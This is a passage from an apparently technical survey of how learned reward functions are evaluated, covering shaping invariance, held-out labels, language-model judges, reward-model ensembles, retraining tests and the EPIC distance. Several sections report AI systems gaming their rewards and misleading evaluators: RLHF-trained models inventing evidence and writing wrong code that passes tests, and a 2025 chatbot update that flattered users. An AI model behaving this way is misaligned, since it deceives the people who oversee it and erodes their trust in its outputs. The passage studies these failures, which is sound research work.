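| Heat to 20 degrees and hold | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, … | −5.61 | 5, 5, 5, −4, −4, … | −15.61 |
| Leave the heater off | −3, −3, −3, … | −30 | −4, −4, −4, … | −40 |

Both returns have fallen by exactly 10, so the return from heating is still higher by 24.39, even though the shaped values look wrong when read one at a time, because they reward a room that is too cold and penalize one at the right temperature. A policy that cooled the room from 18 back to 17 to earn the 5 again would receive −13 while cooling it.

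The potentials cancel along the path. Each state's potential enters the return once with a plus sign, as the destination of one step, and once with a minus sign, as the start of the next, and the discount makes the two equal in size. Over T steps only the ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

As T grows, the first term on the right approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), here −10. This depends only on the starting state, so no policy can change it.

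*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Returns scale by that number too, so their order and the policy that maximises return stay the same. Scale matters under a KL penalty, where multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

For a language model that gives one answer and stops, shaping reduces to adding a separate constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that Bradley–Terry comparisons can't determine these constants. A reward model could add 50 points to every answer about tax and none to answers about poetry without changing any predicted choice. The policy would behave the same, but differences in raw scores across prompts, or between two reward models, would be arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median of several models' scores, so they added a training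 term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The third transformation, *redistribution over next states*, changes the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping the average reward for each state and action the same. Suppose a worn heater warms the room only half the time. Adding 10 points when it works and subtracting 10 when it fails leaves the average unchanged. The transformation also includes any change to the reward for transitions that never happen.

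Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if shaping, positive scaling and redistribution can turn one into the other. If only the best policies have to stay the same, more changes are allowed, because the order of the other policies can change. These extra changes are risky in practice because reinforcement learning often doesn't find the best policy.

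The added points may stop being harmless if the environment changes. If someone replaces the worn heater with one that works nine times in ten, the added points average +8 each time the heater is switched on, which rewards the thermostat for overheating the room. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the data cannot rule out redistribution, the learned reward can take any average value wherever the new environment responds differently from the old one. A robot's reward learned in a simulator with slightly inaccurate physics is therefore not guaranteed to work in the real world. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, so a reward model that scores only a prompt and its answer avoids this particular problem.

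### What unlimited data leave open

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what each kind of data would reveal if there were infinitely much of it:

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full policy of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Shaping and redistribution |
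| Comparisons of short segments, with Bradley–Terry noise | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Comparisons of whole runs from the start, with Bradley–Terry noise | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Comparisons of short segments by someone who never errs | Positive scaling at least, and in some environments much more |

A labeller who sometimes picks the worse option gives more information about the reward than one who never does. Under Bradley–Terry, a person who picks A over B 73% of the time reveals a gap of one point. If the person always picks the better option, the choices show which option is better but not by how much, and the size of the gap matters when a policy must choose between a safe action and a gamble. Gao and colleagues had a version of this problem because their gold model's labels did not record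 how confident it was, so they had to rescale the proxies afterwards against labels that did.

For most of these sources, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the policy is optimal and is used in the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which can leave too much ambiguity when outcomes are uncertain. But all of these results assume that people err exactly as the model describes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that when the data are demonstrations, even a very mild departure from the assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

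### Why subtraction misleads

Even if the true reward were available, the L₂ distance between it and the learned reward (the square root of the summed squared differences) would be a poor check. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain that this distance can be large between rewards that rank policies identically and small between rewards that rank them in opposite order. For example, let R be the thermostat's reward at the four temperatures: −3, −2, −1 and 0. The distance between R and 10R is about 33.7, although the two rank every policy identically. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only about 0.07, 450 times smaller, although the second makes the coldest room the best one.

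The measures EPIC, DARD and STARC, which a later section examines, remove some or all of the harmless differences before comparing rewards. They too need something to compare the learned reward with, so researchers use stand-ins for the true reward.

### Held-out human labels

The easiest substitute for the true reward is a set of human comparisons that the reward model never saw in training. Testing the model on them shows whether it has memorised its training data or failed to learn from it. The test gives little evidence of how well the model scores answers unlike those in the set, which a policy moves towards.

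Human disagreement also limits what the test can show. Casper and colleagues collect reports of 63% to 77% agreement, both among annotators and between annotators and researchers. If every label independently matches the true preference with the same probability, that range means each label is right about 75% to 87% of the time. A perfect reward model would then score no higher than that, and a developer could not tell its apparent errors from a flawed model's real ones. The calculation assumes one true preference, but some disagreement comes from people wanting different things, and a single reward function fitted to all of them matches the majority's preference.

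Mistakes that labellers share are worse, because held-out labels contain them too. Casper and colleagues give an example in which option A is always worth 1 and option B is worth 10, but evaluators notice B's value in only 40% of cases and otherwise rate it at 0. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that learns to prefer A fits this data correctly and will also agree with most fresh labels from the same people, even though B is worth more. Casper and colleagues also recount an experiment in which people judged from flat images whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it.

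### When approval is both the lesson and the exam

Developers who distrust held-out labels often train the policy and ask people to judge the result. This tests the answers the policy actually gives, but as Casper and colleagues observe, human approval is then the basis for both training and testing, so both are subject to the same errors. If people overrate confident prose, the reward model learns to overrate it too, the policy learns to produce it, and the evaluators then rate it too highly.

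*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with correctness on two tasks where the correct answer could be established. The models answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more if they judged correctly. After RLHF, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With a reward model trained specifically for the task, evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, the rate rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write partly wrong code that passed every test the evaluators ran.

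The programming task shows that human labels can completely fail to reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues noticed that people check code with a few simple tests, so their training reward was based on passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49. Ranking rewards by their agreement with human labels would therefore have placed the flawed reward above the true one.

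These evaluators were in a hurry and the models were small (about 7 billion parameters), so the size of the effect may not carry over. The same pattern has occurred in a product. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it. The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* adds that tests before release generally looked good and that users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User trials were unlikely to expose the problem because the model had learned to please users. Some of the company's testers did find the model slightly "off", as *The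 User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, but the company gave more weight to the positive trials.

### Simulators and gold reward models

In a video game or a physics simulation, the programmers wrote the reward, so researchers can hide it from the learning algorithm, use it to generate labels, and then score the final policy with it. This measures the regret directly and shows which stage failed more clearly than any other stand-in for the true reward. A low score on the hidden reward suggests a failure in reward learning if the policy scores well on the learned reward, and a failure in policy learning if it scores badly on that too.

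A test in which a program does the labelling can't reveal problems with how people label. A written reward also doesn't always match what its writers wanted. Wen and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets over and over, because the game rewarded it for doing so.

For text, where no formula exists, a gold reward model serves as the true reward. Researchers usually make it much larger than the models being tested, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network to capture (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). The method is still in use. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), for example, takes the public reward model ArmoRM as its ground truth. With a gold model, researchers can measure how a proxy drifts from its target at every step of optimisation, at almost no cost. *Mitigating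 Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges that the difference between such synthetic settings and real ones is an important concern, but people are expensive and can't provide scores in time. The paper's own "realistic" test replaces the gold model with GPT-4o imitating a human.

If the gold model and the proxy share a flaw, both give high scores to outputs that exploit it. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones. They worried that the larger model's errors might be correlated with those of the smaller models, so they added a second judge from another model family that had not been trained on those preferences.

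Gleave and colleagues suggest a way to make a stand-in of this kind rigorous. A benchmark's creators do the work once to obtain a stand-in whose distance from the true reward is at most ε. Because EPIC satisfies the triangle inequality, any other reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε. Establishing ε still requires some access to the true reward.

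### Checkable answers

For arithmetic, or code with thorough tests, a program can check whether an answer is correct, unaffected by fatigue or flattery. Such checks can reveal when reward rises but accuracy doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was rewarded by several language models that evaluated its solutions to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

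A check covers only what someone wrote into it. The programming dataset that Wen and colleagues used has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program that passes two of them can fail the rest. A reward model's record on mathematics also doesn't show that it can judge tact or clarity, which are the qualities people need a learned reward for.

### Language models as judges

A strong language model can compare answers on any subject for a fraction of a cent, and many evaluations now treat its verdict as the truth. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such judges, released up to April 2026, on about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of answers compared by human experts, the best judges matched the experts about 85% of the time. Norman and colleagues prefer *Cohen's kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

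$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the experts agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed if each had handed out the same mix of verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The 85% agreement came with a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of this drop, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement were 50%. The raw percentage also leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest. Disagreement among the experts accounts for part of the shortfall too, as *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites 81% agreement between humans on this benchmark.

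Some of the judges did far better on items whose answers were objectively right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench, which consists of such items, compared with 0.49 on MT-Bench. But six of the 21 judges did worse on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.47 to 0.28, and from fifth place to twentieth.

Repeating a judgement doesn't expose its flaws. Two judges were each highly consistent across repeated judgements, with a reliability above 0.95, yet strongly favoured answers based on their position in the pair. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders. Swapping the order detects this bias. None of the 21 judges showed more than a slight preference for longer answers, so that older concern has faded.

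A detailed rubric can bring judges' scores very close to people's. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, three judges and a security expert graded the same work under one rubric. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96 and a weighted kappa of 0.94. Rubrics don't always help so much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge, called a decision model, and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The language models also repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. One likely reason for the difference is that most rubrics cover less factual questions than whether an agent closed a security hole.

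The main reason not to treat a judge's verdicts as the truth is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As judges, the models overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated stronger models because a judge cannot credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself, so a judge is least reliable when the policy has become stronger than the judge.

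Tests of reward models also rely on judges. For its factual part, *RewardBench 2* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, had a Claude model check the result, and discarded the roughly 30% on which the two disagreed. This removes mistakes that only one of the models made, but not those that both made.

### Agreement among reward models

If no single reward can be trusted, Gleave and colleagues propose grouping rewards learned with different methods or datasets. They reason that a large cluster is more likely to be correct.

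Disagreement between reward models is informative. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds of the two training phases. The models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when they chose the best of 16 answers, two models with different seeds for the first phase, pretraining, picked different answers more than half the time. Accuracy on the held-out labels had not revealed this difference. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained on one of the models, and a developer can track this growth without any human labels.

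Agreement proves less. All of Eisenstein and colleagues' models shared some tastes, and their policies exploited them: assistants fell into formulaic answers, and summaries tuned for factual accuracy became too short. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 4 with every judge overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases. Extra judges hardly help when their errors are correlated. With an average correlation ρ between errors of equal size, J judges are worth only

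$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges count as 1.8, and no number of them counts as more than 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training: as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges on the one that the biased average reward would produce.

Finding a shared error takes information from outside the group. Afrin and Shihab show that one stronger judge is not enough, because its own random errors look exactly like an error common to all the others. Two outside measures can distinguish these errors if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the group's. The researcher subtracts each measure from the group's scores and calculates the covariance of the two sets of differences, which cancels the outside measures' errors and leaves the group's. Afrin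 and Shihab consider this most credible when the measures work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. The best pairing is therefore available mainly on tasks with checkable answers, where developers least need a learned reward.

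## What does training a fresh policy on the learned reward reveal?

The oldest way to judge a learned reward is to optimise it and watch what the resulting policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the *rollout method* (a rollout is one recorded run of a policy) and trace it to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning. The method is appealing because regret depends on what policies do, and it examines a policy's behaviour. Judging that behaviour still requires human evaluators, a simulator's hidden reward or some other stand-in for the true reward.

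### Cost and wrong verdicts

Testing a reward by training a fresh policy takes a full training run, and usually several, because results vary with the random seed. Gleave and colleagues timed the method on a toy task in which a point accelerates left or right along a line. One policy took about 16 minutes to train, so testing five rewards with three seeds each would take over four hours. A quick version of their own distance measure, EPIC, compared the same five rewards in 17 seconds without training a policy.

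The method gives a *false negative* when the reward is good but the optimiser fails to maximise it. The policy then behaves badly, and an observer who looks only at the behaviour blames the reward.

Training a fresh policy can also give a *false positive*. Suppose an agent can reach three states, and the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants, so further runs in the same environment won't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C instead of B.

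A change in how the environment responds to the agent's actions can also expose an error. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards on a three-by-three grid that lead to the same best route as long as every move succeeds. When the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction, the best route under one of them shifts to the top row, where the agent takes a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling off a cliff with a penalty of 4. The two rewards would have looked equivalent in a rollout on the non-slippery grid.

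### The policy that came with the reward

When researchers alternate between updating a reward and updating a policy, they end up with both, and until 2023 most of them judged the reward by that policy. This takes no extra work, but it is a weak test. The policy learned from a series of rewards, each fitted to the policy's behaviour at the time, so the final reward may never have had to train a policy from scratch.

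The *retraining test* removes this advantage. Researchers freeze the final reward, train a new, randomly initialised policy on it and judge that policy instead. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* calls the original policy the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*.

In an early experiment, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) froze the reward model from the best run on each of nine Atari games and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a fixed reward model should make a game easier to learn than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, so the poor scores came from an inaccurate reward model rather than a failure to optimise it.

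Gleave and colleagues found an even sharper split in PointMaze, where a simulated ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Two of their rewards came from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL). In this method a classifier learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the policy's, the policy trains to pass as the expert, and the reward comes out of the classifier. The table gives average true returns, where higher is better:

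| Reward | Policy trained alongside | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, scoring states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, scoring states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both AIRL policies did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but fresh policies trained on the same two rewards failed badly. Each reward came from the best of five AIRL runs, so an average run would probably do no better. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards are reasonable for the moves the AIRL policies make but not for the different moves a policy makes when it starts from scratch. A weak optimiser probably doesn't explain the failures, since the same algorithm did well on the true reward and on the preference-based one, and the AIRL rewards were also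 far from the true reward in EPIC distance.

The last column shows a milder case of optimiser failure. With the wall moved, policies trained on the true reward scored worse than those trained on the preference-based reward. No learned reward can have a better optimal policy than the true reward, so either training on the true reward did not find an optimal policy or the difference arose by chance across the nine seeds.

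Other researchers have had better results with AIRL. The paper that introduced it, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), used a harder test, retraining in a changed environment, and reported that state-only rewards transferred well to a maze with a shifted wall and to a partly disabled simulated ant. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported good transfer on both tasks when one algorithm learned the reward and a different one, soft actor-critic, trained the new policy. The result held for six snapshots of the reward in each task, so it did not depend on picking one favourable snapshot. The choice of optimiser may therefore explain part of the disagreement, though each study also learned its own rewards.

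### More training for the original, worse results for its successor

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* devoted an experiment to the retraining test, using HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort. A program labelled 2,000 pairs of short clips using the true reward, with Bradley–Terry noise. The pairs arrived over 50 rounds, and between rounds the policy trained on the latest learned reward.

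The researchers varied only how long the policy trained between rounds. Total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, or roughly 20,000 to 160,000 per round, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five fresh policies on each reward, for 50 retrainings per total. They trained the fresh policies with the same algorithm as the originals and scored both on the true reward.

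As the budget grew, the original policies improved, but new policies trained on the learned reward got worse. A researcher who chose the budget by the original policy's performance would therefore have picked the reward that was least useful for training another policy. The network is unlikely to have been too small to represent the true reward, because in HalfCheetah that reward is close to a weighted sum of the network's inputs.

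The paper attributes this result to the clips being compared. With 160,000 steps between rounds, the policy soon runs well, after which nearly every new clip shows good running. In an example dataset from the largest budget, the clips were concentrated at high rewards, while one from the smallest budget covered the whole range. A reward model fitted to the high-reward clips learns fine distinctions among good runs but little about the stages between flailing and running. The original policy got through those stages with earlier versions of the reward, but a fresh policy has only the final version to guide it.

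This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment varied the data only by changing the training budget. The result also didn't carry over to a small grid world, where larger budgets did no noticeable harm to the retrained policies, even though the learned reward drifted away from the true one in EPIC distance after 400,000 steps. The researchers suspect that performance can't decline gradually in such a simple world, because the policy either finds the best route under each round's reward or explores too little for reward learning to work at all.

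### Two rooms and five networks

A second experiment in the paper shows a different failure, using a 20-by-20 grid split into an inside room and an outside room by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying inside. Since the original policy mostly stays inside, few comparisons cover the outside room, so the reward network's scores for that room are largely arbitrary.

Here the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward instead of training one, so poor optimisation cannot explain the results. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The network had sometimes given an outside cell a higher score than any cell inside, and the new policy went there. The paper calls these scores *reward delusions*.

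The researchers then trained five networks on different resamples of the comparisons, put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. This removed the failures, and every retrained policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so evaluating only those policies would have shown no benefit from the ensemble.

An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose inside cells score 10, and each network's scores for 200 unvisited cells are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 6. A single network will score about ten of the unvisited cells above 10. If the five networks err independently, their average has a standard deviation of 2.7, and the expected number of unvisited cells averaging above 10 drops to 0.02. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the networks share, and Eisenstein and colleagues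 found such errors in language-model ensembles.

### Telling a bad reward from a failed optimiser

If the retrained policy does badly, scoring both it and the original policy with the frozen reward can help identify the cause. If the original earns more learned return than the fresh policy, the optimiser has missed a policy that scores higher. If the fresh policy earns more learned return but less true return, the reward is at fault. Both problems can occur together, because a reward can be wrong in some places and hard to learn from in others.

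*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies both problems in inverse reinforcement learning. Older algorithms trained a policy to completion on every candidate reward, so they tested retraining as they ran. Modern ones save computation by training the policy only a little after each change to the reward, so they don't include this test. In experiments with simulated walking robots, policies retrained on the final reward stopped improving well below the expert's level, and on one robot, Ant, their true return was negative.

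Sapora and colleagues made three main changes to how the reward was learned. They kept the behaviour of all past policies in the training data, used five policies and five reward networks, and occasionally reset a policy to random. Retrained policies then did much better, given enough time. The stored behaviour and the resets both keep mistakes typical of early training in the data, which fits the explanation for HalfCheetah, although these rewards were learned from an expert policy's demonstrations rather than from comparisons.

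Some of the improved rewards were still slow to learn from. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can greatly affect how quickly an optimiser finds it. In the thermostat example, a room at 17 degrees earns −3 on the first step whether the heater is on or off, so the learner has to discover the benefit of heating from later rewards. If the potential of each temperature is the best return achievable from it (−5.61 at 17 degrees and −2.9 at 18), the shaped reward is −3 + 0.9 × (−2.9) + 5.61 = 0 for heating and −3 + 0.9 × (−5.61) + 5.61 = −2.44 for leaving the heater off. The first-step rewards now show which action is better. With a short training budget, the shaped reward could pass a retraining test that the original fails, although both have the same optimal policy.

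Sapora and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary method to search for a shaping term that speeds up retraining. The method tried 64 candidates in each of 300 generations, and each candidate needed part of a training run. Doing 19,200 partial runs is practical only in a fast simulator. With the evolved term, fresh policies matched or exceeded the expert on two of the robots.

A usable reward can also look worthless when judged by the original policy. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. With one method, the policy trained alongside the reward reached its destination in only 4.2% of test voyages, compared with 8.9% for random moves. Fresh policies trained on the frozen reward reached it in 59.2%. Arrival rate is only a partial test of the reward, though, because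 captains want more than to reach port, and nobody has a true reward for these ships to compare it with.

Two other results from the same study show how much an evaluation by retraining can depend on when training stops and which random seed is used. On a simpler, linear reward, the success rate rose to 38.5% during retraining and then fell to 17.5% as the ships learned to loiter in high-scoring waters. Stopping at the peak would have hidden this flaw in the reward. Another reward gave a success rate of 35% with a standard deviation of 24 points across three seeds, so a single retraining would have been very weak evidence of its quality.

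### A repaired reward under longer training

A developer can write a rough reward formula and use comparisons to correct it, instead of learning the whole reward from data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents one version of this, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which adds a learned correction to the formula at each step. In one of the paper's test problems, the formula rewards self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic on a motorway. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can join and slow the traffic down.

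In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, which need not be good. The correction to the formula has to fit the preferences between runs, but the loss also penalises changing the score of either run in a pair that the formula already ranked correctly. When the formula ranked a pair wrongly, the loss penalises only changes to the better run's score, so lowering the worse run's score can fix the ranking without a penalty. These penalties fade over the rounds, in case the formula has errors other than scoring bad runs too high.

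Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues retrained fresh policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing, with three seeds each. When training lasted as long as it had during the repair, the policies were near-optimal in all three. Longer training did not hurt the traffic policies, and it improved the lockdown policies. In insulin dosing, where the policy has to keep a simulated diabetic patient's glucose at a healthy level, the policies eventually got worse with longer training.

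These rewards still work when a fresh policy is trained on them, possibly because the formula gives sensible scores where comparisons are missing. In a separate test on a small grid world, replacing the formula with a random neural network kept PBRR from reaching near-optimal performance. A program that knew the true reward, not people, supplied all the preferences in these experiments.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend retraining for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible if the algorithm is also the same, but a more efficient algorithm could reach the harmful region in fewer steps. The glucose reward is safe only up to some amount of optimisation, as in the overoptimisation curves, and a short retraining test cannot show what that limit is.

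### Is one good policy enough?

One practical response to these failures is to deploy the policy trained alongside the reward, if that policy behaves well, and discard the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* accepts this where people need only a passable policy for the exact training environment. It argues that such a method learns a policy from preferences and uses the reward only as a training aid. The developer gives up the option of using the reward with a stronger algorithm, a different network or a new environment.

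Ibarz and colleagues offer a better defence of training the reward and the policy together. They saw persistent reward hacking only after they froze the reward, when new labels could no longer lower the reward for exploits. On this view, the retraining failures are a reason to keep collecting feedback. More feedback helps only if the labellers can recognise the exploit, which the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments often could not. The developer must also keep paying for labels as long as the policy keeps changing.

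The reply often doesn't apply to language models. In the simplest schedule, the developer freezes the reward model before policy training begins, so no policy was trained alongside it and every training run is in effect a retraining. The policy starts from a competent model, though, which probably makes gaps in the data about beginners' mistakes less serious than in HalfCheetah but protects less against reward delusions. None of the retraining experiments described here used language models, so how often each failure occurs in them remains to be measured.

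## Can two reward functions be compared without training a policy?

Retraining is slow, and the result depends on more than the reward. A researcher who has the true reward, or a stand-in for it, can instead compare the two reward functions directly. Three distances published since 2020 do this while ignoring harmless differences such as potential shaping and rescaling. They are *pseudometrics*, meaning that the order of the two functions doesn't matter, the distance between two functions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third, and two different functions can have a distance of zero.

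### EPIC: removing shaping and scale

Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It starts by rewriting each reward in a *canonical form*, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S' are random states, drawn independently from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and A is a random action. Shaping subtracts the current state's potential, Φ(s), from R(s, a, s'). This also lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Shaping also adds γΦ(s'), the discounted potential of the next state, to R(s, a, s'). The average reward for leaving s' falls by Φ(s'), and the formula adds that average with weight γ, so these changes cancel too. The remaining shift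 in the averages is the same for every transition, and the last term cancels it.

A world with two states, 0 and 1, shows the arithmetic. The agent earns 1 point whenever its next state is 1, γ is 0.9, and both states are equally likely in the averages. Shaping with a potential of 5 on state 1 makes the rewards look completely different, but the canonical form doesn't change:

| Transition | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
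|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 → 1 | 1 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, leaving state 0 earns 2.75 on average, leaving state 1 earns −2.25, and the overall average is 0.25. The reward for moving from state 0 to state 1 therefore becomes 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.25) − 2.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.5.

EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the *Pearson distance* between the two canonical rewards:

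$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is their correlation. Correlation ignores positive scaling, so R and 10R are at distance zero. Unrelated rewards are at about 0.71 and opposite rewards at 1. In the two-state world, the plain and shaped rewards are at distance 0, but would be at 0.36 if the canonical step were left out. Small distances correspond to very high correlations: a distance of 0.1 already means a correlation of 0.98.

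Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If π_A* and π_B* are the best policies for the two rewards, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The factor ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards. The coverage constant K is the largest ratio between how often either policy makes a transition at any step and how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. Since the canonical form doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, the bound also applies to untested environments, as long as the data cover the transitions the policies make there.

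The bound is loose, however. If the agent in the two-state world has two actions, "stay" and "switch", and the coverage distribution contains the four possible transitions equally often, then K is 4, because the best policy soon always stays in state 1. With the root-mean-square reward, about 0.71, as the size, the bound is roughly 450 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 10 points here, so the bound is informative only for distances below 0.022, or correlations above 0.999. K can be much larger in larger environments, reaching 40,000 with 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage.

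Correlating the total returns of whole runs is simpler but fails if runs begin in different states, because shaping then adds a different amount to each run's return. When Gleave and colleagues tried it on a task where a point moves along a line, two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart. They also tried a numerical search for the closest equivalent versions of two rewards, which had an error of 0.58 on an equivalent pair and took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC.

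### The mirage

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on PointMaze, the task where a ball has to get around a wall. They measured each reward's distance from the true one with transitions from a policy that acts at random, from an expert policy, and from a mixture of the two. The distances are in thousandths:

| Reward | Random data | Expert data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted directly to reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
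| Learned from preference comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| AIRL, scoring states only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| AIRL, scoring states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| "Mirage" | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

For the four learned rewards, the choice of data changed each distance by less than a factor of two and never changed their order. The order also matched the returns of new policies trained on the rewards, which were high for the first two and low for both AIRL rewards. Four rewards in a good pair and a bad pair are not much evidence of a correlation. Gleave and colleagues found stronger evidence in snapshots taken while the rewards were still being learned, where distance and regret closely tracked each other.

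They designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random movement seldom gets that far and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards when the method uses either kind of data alone. New policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward. Mixing the two kinds of data reveals the problem because the expert's moves take the ball around the wall and the random moves then take it off course.

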